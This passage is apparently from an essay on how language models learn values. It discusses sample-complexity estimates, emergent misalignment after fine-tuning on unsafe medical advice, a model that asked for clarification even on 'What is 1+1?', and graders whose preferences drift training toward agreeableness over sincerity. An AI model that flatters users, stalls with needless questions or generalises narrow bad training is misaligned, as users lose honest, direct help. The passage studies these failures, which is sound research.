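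In this formula, k is the number of features that the expert cares about, ε is the acceptable loss, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ is the discount factor. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the learner has to look about 100 steps ahead, and 1,000 features require about 21 billion demonstrations. Ten features require about 120 million, nearly 180 times fewer.

Complicated values may still be learnable despite these numbers, because the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, and a learner may need far fewer. The formula also assumes that the learner knows the features from the start. For a person's values, finding the right features may be the hardest part, and according to the hypothesis about pointing, pretraining has already done it.

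One reply to the essay cited *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. A few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change, which suggests that morality takes up very little space inside a model. Another commenter objected that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already represents what an elephant is.

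Small datasets can have large effects partly because a model may need very little data to select a concept that took an enormous amount of data to learn. The experiments with health conversations and advice show how much data it takes to change a pretrained model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how much it takes to learn a value from scratch.

Jagadeesh and colleagues offer some evidence that a few broad traits influence many kinds of behaviour. Across OpenAI's models, a single factor explained 28% of the variation in scores on a large set of alignment evaluations, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11, so models that do well on one are only slightly more likely to do well on another. Most of the variation comes from something other than a general tendency to be good.

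### When narrow data points at the wrong concept

If a little narrow data can select a good concept, it can also select a bad one. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and it also behaved worse in areas unrelated to medicine. On one general set of alignment questions, its score fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a model first trained on the beneficial traits fell by only 0.07, but that model had also had much more reinforcement learning in general, which might account for some of its resistance. Health data had broad effects in both directions, so a broad effect doesn't show that the model has learned the concept its developers intended.

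An accidental feature shared by good examples is harder to notice than bad advice. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which the assistant showed good character while giving difficult advice. This improved its behaviour on four quite different safety tests, including Anthropic's email dilemmas, so advice data can work on models other than Claude. In an earlier attempt, the researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples of it doing so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

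Each of those examples was reasonable, and together they might have covered hundreds of topics, but in all of them the request was unclear and the assistant asked a question. The data therefore fitted both "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear", and adding unclear requests on new topics would not have changed that. A few clear requests with direct answers would have fitted only the second rule.

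To find such patterns, the team at Google DeepMind had a language model read batches of the training data and list any that recurred. It then merged the lists and counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample. One common pattern was opening by agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Removing examples with this opening reduced how often the trained model used it from 52% to 41%. The model's score on a test of whether it encouraged delusions barely changed, so the test wouldn't have revealed the pattern.

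The search works for habits that a reader can see, but two concepts can also produce almost identical answers. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be sincere, but its graders slightly prefer answers that agree with them. In most conversations, a sincere answer is also agreeable, and when the two differ, the graders sometimes reward the agreeable one. "Be agreeable" then fits the data slightly better than "be sincere", and collecting more of the same data makes the wrong concept look more likely.

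To train the model to be sincere, the developer needs conversations in which the truth is unwelcome, such as one with a man who wants praise for a business plan that will ruin him. The graders then have to reward the honest answer in these conversations, even though they would rather not hear it.
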